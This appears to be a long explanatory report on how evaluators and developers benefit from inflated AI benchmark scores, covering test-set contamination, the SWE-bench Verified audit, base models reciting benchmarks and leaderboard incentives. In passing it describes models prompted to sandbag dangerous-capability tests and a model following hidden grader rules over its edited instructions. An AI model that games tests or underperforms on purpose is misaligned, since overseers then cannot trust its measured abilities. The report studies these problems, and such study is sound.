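# When evaluators and overseers benefit from inflated AI performance scores

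## Who grades AI systems and what they gain from a high score

AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems to find out what they can do, how well they do it and what harm they might cause. Customers use the results to choose a product, investors to decide where to put money, and regulators to decide which systems need closer control. Many testers benefit when the result looks good. Some work for the company that built the system, some sell services to that company, and others need its permission to test at all. The people best placed to notice an inflated score, meaning one that makes a system look better than it is, often benefit from it.

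### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, consists of 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, hard even for specialists, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds to this definition that a community of researchers typically chooses the benchmark as its shared framework. A benchmark therefore has authority because people agree to use it, and it can keep that authority long after its faults are widely known.

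An evaluation is any organised test of an AI system, for ability or for danger, including a virologist questioning a model to see whether it will help with a hazardous experiment. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score. Preference data are human judgments of which of two model answers is better. Developers train models on these judgments, and some leaderboards (Arena is the best known) rank models by them. An overseer is anyone whose job is to measure, grade or approve an AI system, whether they work inside or outside the company that built it.

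### One model from training to launch

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is the test report that accompanies a new model. The two names refer to one model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic has since announced a successor in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but the system card for version 5.1 gives an unusually full account of who measured what.

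Measurement begins during training. Anthropic recruits workers through data platforms to choose between a model's answers, assess its safety and try to make it behave badly. Their judgments help train the model as well as grade it.

Anthropic's own staff ran most of the evaluations, which involved many decisions. For a set of 71 physics problems, the company had experts correct 31 problem statements that were ambiguous, incomplete or misprinted. Staff dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from its compiled version, because the original program did badly on the hidden tests. An older Claude model graded the answers to Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic disclosed and explained all of this, and the changes may well have made the results more accurate, but the company making these decisions wanted a high score.

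In one comparison with a public leaderboard, Anthropic's own scores were not consistently higher. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Anthropic measured its earlier models Claude Opus 5 at 52.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 42.0%. The leaderboard had them at 51.8% and 44.5%.

Other companies supplied or ran some of the tests. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tested the model on its own benchmark and reported the scores. Proximal did the same with FrontierSWE v2, a set of 34 engineering and research tasks that often take the strongest models close to 20 hours each. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, wrote a chart-reading benchmark that Anthropic ran.

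METR, a nonprofit third-party evaluator, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's model before launch to run a small number of its own tests. It based its assessment mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It also said it had not set out to verify Anthropic's compliance with any threshold in the company's policies.

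Developers largely decide whether outside evaluators get access to their models. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, try Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute did test the model's successor, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists the institute and Apollo Research as outside evaluators.

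Outside evaluators can change a product even on these terms. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, received an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With a separate safety filter switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading screening of synthetic DNA orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

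After launch, leaderboard operators and independent researchers take over the grading. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. A benchmark score can be accurate and still predict office work poorly, so this result doesn't prove that the scores were inflated. But a buyer who read only the ranking would have overestimated both models.

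### What counts as flattering

Developers benefit from high scores on tests of ability but from low scores on tests of danger, which let them avoid extra safeguards, delay and official attention. A developer wants customers to believe that its model writes excellent software and regulators to believe that it cannot hack into a power station, although the two skills overlap.

Eriksson and colleagues describe sandbagging, in which a developer deliberately hides part of a model's capability, for instance to avoid safety regulation. In a 2024 experiment they cite, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on dangerous-capability tests while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. The experiment showed that sandbagging is possible, but not whether any developer has done it.

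The ability to speed up AI research is a selling point for a model, but a large enough speedup would cross a danger threshold in Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic judged that version 5.1 stayed below the threshold and later judged the same of 5.2. Mowshowitz disputed the later judgment, citing a METR estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The company deciding whether the threshold had been crossed also had a product to launch, though the dispute is not evidence of bad faith.

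### Who pays and who gains

Each kind of overseer has a different paymaster and different reasons to welcome a good result.

| Overseer | Who pays | What a flattering result brings | What being found out costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test team | The developer, as employer | A launch on time; customers and investment for the employer | Lost trust and possible legal trouble, mostly for the company |
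| Benchmark author | A university, a grant-giver, the author's own company or a developer | Prominent labs report the benchmark, which brings citations and influence | Researchers abandon the benchmark; the author's reputation suffers |
| Leaderboard operator | Investors, sponsors or developers who buy its services | Developers keep taking part and advertise their rank | Users stop trusting the ranking |
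| Rater and data vendor | The developer pays the vendor, which pays the rater | A renewed contract for the vendor; steady work for the rater | The vendor loses the client; the rater loses pay or access to work |
| Third-party evaluator | Developers, governments or donors | Good relations with the developer and access to its next model | Loss of the reputation for independence on which its work depends |

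According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), a lab that wins a benchmark gains praise, downloads, citations, and public and institutional trust. The people who write and label the test cases get little of this, and often work for low and unstable pay. Benchmark authors have conflicting incentives, because they need famous labs to report results on their test, but a new test also attracts notice when current models fail it.

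*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong et al., 2026) warns of conflicts of interest when evaluators take money from the developers they grade, an arrangement called "issuer pays" in the credit-rating industry. Evaluators can also depend on developers in ways that don't involve money. METR (2026) disclosed in its summary of its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post.

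Evaluators' interests need not always favor flattering results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also covers political and ideological conflicts of interest, which are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. An evaluator whose donors fear AI could benefit from an alarming result.

Complaints about incentives are common in the research literature. Eriksson and colleagues, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the problems they found into nine groups. One systemic flaw they stress is misaligned incentives. Researchers earn more credit for a new model than for a careful evaluation, and companies use benchmarks as marketing. They also see a strong "incentive gap" between academics interested in methods, corporations interested in revenue and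 regulators who must think about consequences.

Almost 55% of the studies date from 2023 or later, so the concern is recent as well as widespread. The review collected studies by following citations outward from one well-known critique, and it included only those whose main subject was a fault in benchmarking. It can therefore show which faults people report, but not what share of published scores is inflated or otherwise wrong.

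### Fraud, toleration and not looking

Arguments about inflated scores often fail to distinguish between fraud, tolerating a known flaw, and not looking for flaws. Fraud requires someone to present a result as sound while knowing that it is false or misleading. A developer who deliberately trained a model on a benchmark's answers and then advertised the score as a measure of skill would be committing fraud. Some public admissions come close to describing fraud. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. They also concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, perhaps impossible, to prove.

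An overseer can tolerate a faulty measure without lying, by knowing about the fault and continuing to use the measure, usually because everyone else does. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) observes that teams may tune a model on the test set, make unlimited submissions or report only selected results, "often within current norms". Testers who follow these norms can cite them in their defence, and would publish lower scores than their competitors if they stopped.

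Overseers who don't check whether a score is inflated are a different case, because they never find out that it is. The clearest example concerns contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions, answers or hidden tests in a model's training data. In an October 2024 study that Eriksson and colleagues cite, developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only 9 of 30 models. The other 21 may not have been contaminated, and their developers may have checked without reporting it, but readers could not tell.

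An overseer can also choose not to check whether a score is inflated, and disclose that it didn't. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools on 49 mathematics problems from papers posted in June 2026, the last month its training data covered. Anthropic wrote that it had not verified whether the data included those papers and could not rule out some contamination. Readers can at least discount a score that comes with such a warning.

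Evaluators may sometimes fail to look for problems without realizing it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites psychological research on auditors and professional judgment and calls for similar work on AI evaluators. Until someone does that work, the case for unconscious bias among AI evaluators rests on analogy with other professions.

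### Goodhart's law and the missing correction

The usual explanation for unreliable benchmarks is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Once a high benchmark score brings in customers, developers work on raising the score, and it becomes a less accurate measure of the ability it was meant to test.

Dave and colleagues built a computer simulation in which a gap opens between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction without anyone planning to cheat. Six simulated developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work over 40 monthly rounds. The gap opens when the benchmarks reward a different mix of skills from the one customers need and developers also learn that chasing benchmarks raises scores faster than serving customers does. Dave and colleagues offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and part of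 the gap follows from how they set it up. For example, a published score can rise or stay level but never fall, which is how they chose to represent public reporting.

Goodhart's law explains the drift but not why it persists, since people can repair a spoiled measure. A benchmark author can retire an old test, a leaderboard operator can remove a doubtful result, and a developer can publish a lower figure. Each of them has to decide that the repair is worth the trouble. A simple inequality, meant as an illustration and not a finding, shows what goes into that decision.

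Suppose an overseer suspects that a score is inflated. Let k be the cost of checking, B the benefit of the high score, q the chance that outsiders expose the inflation, and L the loss if they do. An overseer who checks and corrects pays k and gives up B. One who keeps quiet holds on to B but faces an expected loss of q times L. On self-interest alone, correction pays only if

qL > k + B

If B = 10, k = 1 and L = 50, the right-hand side is 11, so q must exceed 11/50, or 22%. At a 10% chance of exposure, silence means an average loss of 5 and honesty a loss of 11. Making checks free would lower the threshold only to 20%, because the benefit accounts for 10 of the 11. Doubling L to 100 would halve the threshold from 22% to 11%.

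That version assumes the suspicion is correct. If the overseer instead thinks the score is inflated with probability p, the condition becomes qL > B + k/p, because the overseer bears k either way, while B and qL matter only if the score is inflated. At p = 10%, the required chance of exposure rises from 22% to 40%. An overseer therefore has less reason to check a weak suspicion than a strong one, even when checking takes little effort. An overseer who never looked may also be punished less. If the loss were 30 instead of 50, the original 22% threshold would rise to about 37%.

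The inequality describes self-interest, which people's consciences may override. Many testers correct errors out of professional pride, and an outside critic can build a reputation by finding them. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English-French language models, presents a related model of how a developer chooses how much benchmark data to train on. The developer gains by scoring above competitors, but training on this data harms the language model's general ability and risks a penalty if detected. Detection becomes more likely as contamination increases.

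There is some evidence on how large B and q are in practice. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI, which suggests that B can be large. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) refers to a correlation between leaderboard rank and commercial adoption, but better models would rank higher and sell better even if nobody read leaderboards.

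*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on exposure from roughly 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in test settings could explain many of those gaps, and outsiders probably examine famous models more closely than obscure ones, so neither figure is an estimate of q. But a sceptic usually has no second score to compare with the first, and producing one is hard. Where both a developer and a third party had reported, third parties had filled in the settings needed to repeat the test at a rate of 16.6%, and developers at 0.0%.

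## Why developers leave test questions in their training data

A developer can raise a benchmark score without improving its model by training the model on the benchmark's questions. The model can then recall answers it would otherwise have to work out, which makes its score a poor guide to how it would do on new questions. This can happen without any plan, because developers collect test questions along with other text from the web. Removing them takes work and lowers the score, so developers have a reason to leave them in.

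### How the questions get in

Developers train language models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and they copy much of this text from the web, where benchmark questions also appear. *Gaperon*, a paper from the French research institute Inria, searched the training data of OLMo-2, which is public, for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It found exact matches for 24% of the questions, compared with 1% in the data for the earlier OLMo-1. One source was an educational website that had posted a large part of the electrical engineering questions with answers and explanations. The 24% figure is rough because the search missed copies with different formatting and counted stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" as matches.

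OLMo-2's training data included MMLU questions because its developers used DCLM, a public collection of web pages that included a site with those questions. A developer who builds on someone else's dataset inherits whatever test questions it contains.

Benchmark authors also build tests from text that is already public. HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most likely ending to an everyday scene, takes many of its scenes from the how-to site WikiHow. For 19% of those questions, *Gaperon* found the last sentence of the scene and its correct ending, word for word, in OLMo-2's training data. OLMo-2 scored 4.3 points higher on these questions than on WikiHow questions in general. Most of the other models tested also did slightly better on them, so the questions may be easier, or the other models' training data may include the same pages.

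Coding benchmarks have a similar problem. Developers train on public code repositories, and several benchmarks consist of bugs that programmers have already fixed in those repositories. The answer is then in the repository, and often in the release notes.

Developers can make contamination worse by trying to improve their data. They usually run web pages through a classifier, a small model that scores each page for quality, and keep only the best. *Gaperon* tested the effect by hiding 35 benchmark questions with their answers among 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranking all of them with four classifiers. The classifier behind OLMo-2's data put every hidden question from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, in the top 5%. Suppose one page in a million contains a test question. If that page is among the 50,000 a developer keeps by taking the top 5%, the rate becomes one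 in 50,000, or 20 times higher.

The sample of 35 was small, but the result has a plausible explanation. The classifier's makers had trained it to favor text that resembles short questions with clear answers, as exam questions do. The *Gaperon* team's own classifier, trained to judge general writing quality, did not favor the test questions much. A developer using the first kind of filter would see benchmark scores rise and could reasonably conclude that the data had improved.

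Deliberate contamination is also easy. The *Gaperon* team openly continued training some of its models on a mixture containing up to 75% test questions. Benchmark scores rose to competitive levels, while the quality of the models' writing fell moderately. Even with that much test material, the models beat comparable open models only modestly, so small models, at least, evidently do not memorise a test easily.

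An outsider can show that a model recites a test question, but the recitation looks the same whether an engineer added the test file on purpose or a web crawler picked it up. Developers rarely publish the data records and internal messages that would show which happened.

A developer can also know that its data probably contains test questions and decide to leave them there. The *Gaperon* team wrote that it had considered removing them but decided not to. It wasn't sure that removing them was in its interest, since it would be comparing its models with others whose makers had not cleaned their data thoroughly. The researchers were publicly funded, had no product to sell, and volunteered this information. A company promoting a launch would have a stronger reason to leave the questions in and less reason to disclose it.

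### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of how well AI could program. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the problem report and the code as it stood before the fix. The model succeeds if its change passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and discard the faulty ones.

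On February 23, 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI had investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark.

One warning sign was that OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, which came from the Django project, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. The model may have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark's own files, and a human expert on Django might have known it too. But the model still used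 knowledge of the real fix to pass a test for which the instructions alone were not enough.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question another of its models, GPT-5.2-Chat, as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task in the set. It gave GPT-5 each task's identification number, description, correct fix and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce anything it had memorized, adapting its approach to the replies. A judge model graded each reply for contamination, from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

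All three models had been trained on at least some of the material. Given part of a sentence from one task description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the condition that programmers had added to Django's login code and placed it in the right function of the right file. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word. Given only a task's number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact change to a rule for valid usernames.

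OpenAI published examples but no rates, so its audit shows that each model had seen some of the tasks or their solutions, but not how many it had seen or how many points this added to its score. The audit also doesn't support a ranking of the three companies, because OpenAI chose models without extended reasoning and acknowledged that they probably differed a good deal in ability.

The audit also found faults in the tasks themselves. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required the solution to be written in one particular way. For example, one task's tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the instructions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.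 In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the instructions. The remaining 7 had various other faults.

Because o3 had struggled with all 138 tasks, this part of the audit was well suited to finding errors that lower scores but not errors that raise them. If a task's tests are so loose that wrong solutions pass, a model will usually appear to have solved it and the task will be left out of the sample. The other 362 tasks may contain such errors, and the 59.4% figure cannot be applied to the whole benchmark.

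Even so, the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, not far above the record of 80.9%. Contamination also helps more on faulty tasks, because when the instructions leave out something the tests require, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage that skill alone cannot provide. Further gains near the top of the scale could therefore come from better memory as easily as from better programming.

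OpenAI sells coding models, so like any developer it had an interest in which test its customers look at. It was recommending that the industry switch to SWE-bench Pro, a data vendor's product on which it already reported its own results. But it was also criticising a benchmark that it had made itself, and some of the most damaging evidence concerned its own model. OpenAI also ran its contamination probe on SWE-bench Pro, using a method it chose itself, and found fewer and milder cases, with no model able to reproduce a complete fix.

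### Base models that recite the test

An audit that relies on coaxing leaves some doubt about how much the questioner gave away. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a test of base models, which have been pre-trained on large amounts of text but have not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot or an agent. A base model just continues whatever text it receives.

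Evaluators usually test a base model by showing it a few solved questions followed by an unsolved one, and stopping it once it has answered. Qin and colleagues removed the instruction to stop. After answering, the model kept writing, usually producing more questions in the same style. The researchers compared these questions with the rest of the benchmark. Some matched, and none of those had appeared in the model's input, so it must have got them from somewhere else.

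Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the correct answer together in one item. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different program that worked equally well didn't count.

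ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which Baidu released in November 2026, met this standard repeatedly. Given one HumanEval problem, it wrote out the next four in order with their official solutions, including a typing error ("examble") from the original. Given a question from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science and common sense, it produced 15 more, of which 14 were complete matches. A model that had not seen these questions would be very unlikely to produce them in the same order and with the same error.

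The researchers tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. Leakage varied greatly between models, as the four benchmarks in the table show. The last two columns cover all 20.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | GSM8K leaked | GPQA leaked | Average score | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
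| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

The Anti-Hack score is the researchers' attempt to remove the benefit of leakage. They mark every leaked question wrong, whatever the model answered, and keep the total number of questions the same:

Anti-Hack score = (correct answers to questions not found to be leaked) ÷ (all questions)

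On this measure ERNIE loses 16.6 points and drops from first of the four to last. DeepSeek and Tencent lose 1.5 and 1.3 points, which probably overstates their leakage, because about a third of each loss comes from WinoGrande, a benchmark made of paired sentences that differ by one word. A model that has seen one sentence can easily write the other, so Qin and colleagues warn against treating those matches as leaks.

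Marking leaked questions wrong is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66 because the matching rule flagged all but 6 of the 164 problems as leaked, and ERNIE solved all 6. The published tables also make it possible to drop the leaked questions from the test instead, though the researchers did not do this. ERNIE then scores about 97% on OpenBookQA and 86% on GSM8K. Its average across the 20 benchmarks is about 84, still the highest of the four, whereas marking the leaked questions wrong puts it last.

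The gentler calculation probably gives ERNIE too high a score. If a model can recite 85% of a test, the rest was probably in its training data too, even though the model didn't write those questions out during the probe. The strict rule also misses near-copies. If a recited question counts as leaked even without its options or answer, ERNIE's Anti-Hack average falls further, to 60.93.

GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, provides better evidence that leakage raised a score. ERNIE's overall score of 59% made it look clearly better at science than the other three models, which had no detected leaks and scored between 48% and 51%. But ERNIE answered 76% of the leaked questions correctly and only 50% of the others, so its lead disappeared on the questions it had not recited. The leaked questions may have been easier, but 26 points is a large gap to explain that way.

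Baidu does not appear to have replied publicly as of early December 2026. The leakage was uneven, as ERNIE reproduced no complete questions from HellaSwag or from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. That pattern does little to show what happened, because it could have come from a crawler that picked up some test files and missed others or from an engineer who added a few files by hand.

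### Hidden rules and altered tasks

Contamination can also enter after pre-training, when developers train a model to carry out tasks. The clearest recent signs come from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October 2026. In a report published on November 3, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research examined its work on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the model can't see the tests that grade each task. According to Qin and colleagues, Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23.3% of attempts the model's output included rules that existed only in those hidden tests, as though they had been part of its instructions. This never happened with its predecessor, Kimi K3. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

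Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attempt per task. An automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%), compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. With so few tasks, the drop from the original 23.3% to 14.3% could be due to chance alone. The researchers also wrote the opening of each model's reasoning and asked it directly to list its instructions. The newer model listed hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks and the older one on 6.

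One task requires a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify the vocal ranges. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden tests enforce. A musician could make a fair guess at them, and some of the judge's other matches may be good guesses too. The comparison with Kimi K3 is more persuasive, because the older model could presumably have guessed just as well.

The comparison also narrows down where the rules came from. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the two models share a base and differ mainly in their later training. Moonshot said it had given the new model much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good grade. If those tasks included the benchmark's own, or close copies with the same tests, the model could have learned the rules by being graded on those tasks. No public evidence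 shows what Moonshot trained the model on, and the company does not appear to have responded to either report.

Hints of the problem appeared before K3.1 Pro. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reviewed 2,544 of the older model's attempts at biology tasks and found that it kept referring to a "grader", even where there was none. On nearly every biology benchmark, it also scored well below the level its coding scores had suggested. LatchBio publishes those benchmarks, and a model can be better at programming than at biology. But repeated references to a grader are what one would expect from heavy training on graded tasks.

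Developers can raise a score without training on the test questions, by training on very similar ones. Qin and colleagues call this benchmaxxing and reserve benchleaking for cases where the test itself gets into the training data. MaxxBench, a benchmark by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, tests for benchmaxxing by changing familiar tasks, such as by requiring lowercase filenames. It starts from DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks marketed as new. Epoch AI explains that the vendor Datacurve, which made DeepSWE, wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects concerned.

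On 89 of these tasks, Qin and colleagues found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These results are weaker evidence than the recited test questions. The altered tasks may be harder, and without human programmers or an older model for comparison, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from overfitting. Still, a model that understood the original tasks should have been able to handle lowercase filenames.

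### The contamination game

High scores bring immediate rewards. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, called the launch potentially historic because of the model's benchmark results, and predicted that it would become the top open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. Moonshot's own announcement reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The model later turned out to have information about that benchmark's hidden rules. The launch coverage came out ten days before the R40 report.

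Baidu was also under pressure. Its chief executive had called open-source AI a "wealth trap", but the company released ERNIE 5.5 openly. ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) attributes the reversal largely to competition from DeepSeek and other open models. These cases show what a company would give up if it cleaned its data while its rivals did not, but they do not prove that either company wanted contaminated data.

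*Gaperon* sets out this problem as a game between developers. Each one chooses a contamination level c, from 0 (no benchmark data in training) to 1 (nothing but benchmark data). The payoff to a developer is

u = m(c − c̄) − αc − βp(c) − γ

where c̄ is the average contamination level of the other developers, m is the value of outscoring them, and α is the rate at which contamination harms the model's general ability. The expected penalty, βp(c), is the penalty β times the probability of detection, which rises from 0 to 1 as c does. The fixed cost γ applies only if c is above zero.

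A developer cannot control c̄, so it drops out of the decision. What remains is whether (m − α)c, the net gain from contamination, outweighs the expected penalty and the fixed cost. If m is no larger than α, contamination never pays and every developer chooses zero. If m is larger, a developer keeps raising c until a little more would add as much to the expected penalty as it adds to the gain. That happens at the level c* where

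βp′(c*) = m − α

and p′ is the rate at which the probability of detection rises. The developer goes ahead if the total gain at that level covers the fixed cost:

(m − α)c* − βp(c*) ≥ γ

Every developer in the model faces the same weights, so they all choose c*. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no developer can do better by changing its choice alone.

Take two developers, with m = 10, α = 2, β = 10 and γ = 1, and let the probability of detection be c². The rate of increase is then 2c, so the condition becomes 20c* = 8, and c* = 0.4. At that level the net gain is 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 and the expected penalty is 10 × 0.16 = 1.6, which leaves 1.6 to cover a fixed cost of 1. Contamination pays. The payoffs, with the first developer's listed first, are:

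| | Second developer clean | Second developer contaminates |
|---|---|---|
| First developer clean | 0, 0 | −4, 0.6 |
| First developer contaminates | 0.6, −4 | −3.4, −3.4 |

If the second developer keeps its data clean, the first gains 0.6 by contaminating its own. If the second contaminates, the first loses 4 by staying clean and 3.4 by contaminating too. Contaminating is better by 0.6 either way, so both do it, and each ends up 3.4 worse off than if neither had. Their advantages over each other cancel out, but the damage to their models and the risk of exposure remain, and customers see two inflated scores.

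Fairly small changes can break this equilibrium. If the penalty doubles to 20, the best contamination level falls to 0.2 and the gain there is 0.8, which is less than the fixed cost, so both developers keep their training data clean. Cutting the value of a benchmark lead from 10 to 8 has the same effect because the gain falls to 0.9. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why *Gaperon* recommends both better detection and tests on which contamination gives less of an advantage.

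The team believes that m is larger than α in practice, because the field values a lead on well-known benchmarks more than good writing, but it has not measured either quantity. Current detectors can miss contamination.

The model's formula for c* gives the best choice only if the chance of detection rises at an increasing rate with contamination. If most of the risk comes at the start, a developer would do best with either no contamination or the maximum. More importantly, the model treats clean data as free and contamination as having a fixed cost, when in practice contamination is the default and developers have to pay to remove it. Attaching the cost to removal instead would strengthen the incentive to leave test questions in.

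The results for the four base models fit the game less well. Identical developers should choose the same level of contamination, but the Anti-Hack losses range from 1.3 to 16.6 points. These companies compete in the same market, so some must have faced different costs, been more careful, valued honesty more or had better luck.

### How hard it is to keep the tests out

Developers can reasonably argue that nobody can fully clean a dataset as large as theirs. Baidu trained ERNIE 5.5 on 33.5 trillion tokens, according to ChinaTechNews. HumanEval's problems and solutions come to perhaps 30,000 tokens, or about a billionth of that. Copies appear with different formatting in tutorials, student assignments and other people's datasets, and a filter strict enough to catch them all would also remove similar ordinary text.

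For some benchmarks, removing all the test material from the training data would make the model less useful. The solutions to SWE-bench Verified are part of Django and other widely used programs, and a coding assistant trained without Django's current code would be less helpful to programmers. OpenAI accepts that contamination from such sources is hard to avoid. It suggests that benchmark authors password-protect their files and include canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that let developers find and delete any page containing the test. Canary strings work only if developers search for them and people who copy the questions also copy the string.

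The defence is much stronger for reworded questions than for exact copies. ERNIE reproduced HumanEval with its original typing error, and a search for the benchmark's text should have found such exact copies. To run that search, a developer needs only a list of the benchmarks on which it plans to report scores, which it already has. The search would cost very little compared with training, although it might still miss some copies.

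DeepSeek's and Tencent's results also count against the idea that heavy leakage is unavoidable. Both companies train on large amounts of web text, yet their base models recited none of OpenBookQA or GPQA and less than a tenth of HumanEval. Their average scores were 77.95 and 79.86, and fell only slightly after the Anti-Hack adjustment. Qin and colleagues caution that finding no leaks doesn't prove the data is clean, since a model can learn from a test question without being able to recite it. But the comparison shows that a developer can avoid the most blatant contamination and still build a strong model.

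These companies gained little on ordinary scores by keeping test questions out of their training data. Tencent's model has the highest Anti-Hack average of the four, but it ranks third on ordinary scores, behind the two models that had memorised most of HumanEval.

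## How leaderboards reward picking the best of many private tests

A leaderboard can avoid most contamination by using new questions every day. Arena, the best-known ranking of chatbots, gets its questions and votes from the public, so it has no fixed test that could end up in a model's training data. But a developer can still test many versions of a model in private and publish only the highest score. Because every score contains some random error, the highest will usually be too high, even though every vote is genuine.

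LMSYS, a group of university researchers, launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. It later became LMArena, and a company that also sells evaluations to AI developers now runs it as Arena. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

### How votes become scores

A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

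Arena could simply rank models by the share of votes they win, but a model that had met weak opponents would come out too high. It uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a formula that gives each competitor a single strength. If models A and B have scores S_A and S_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64%.

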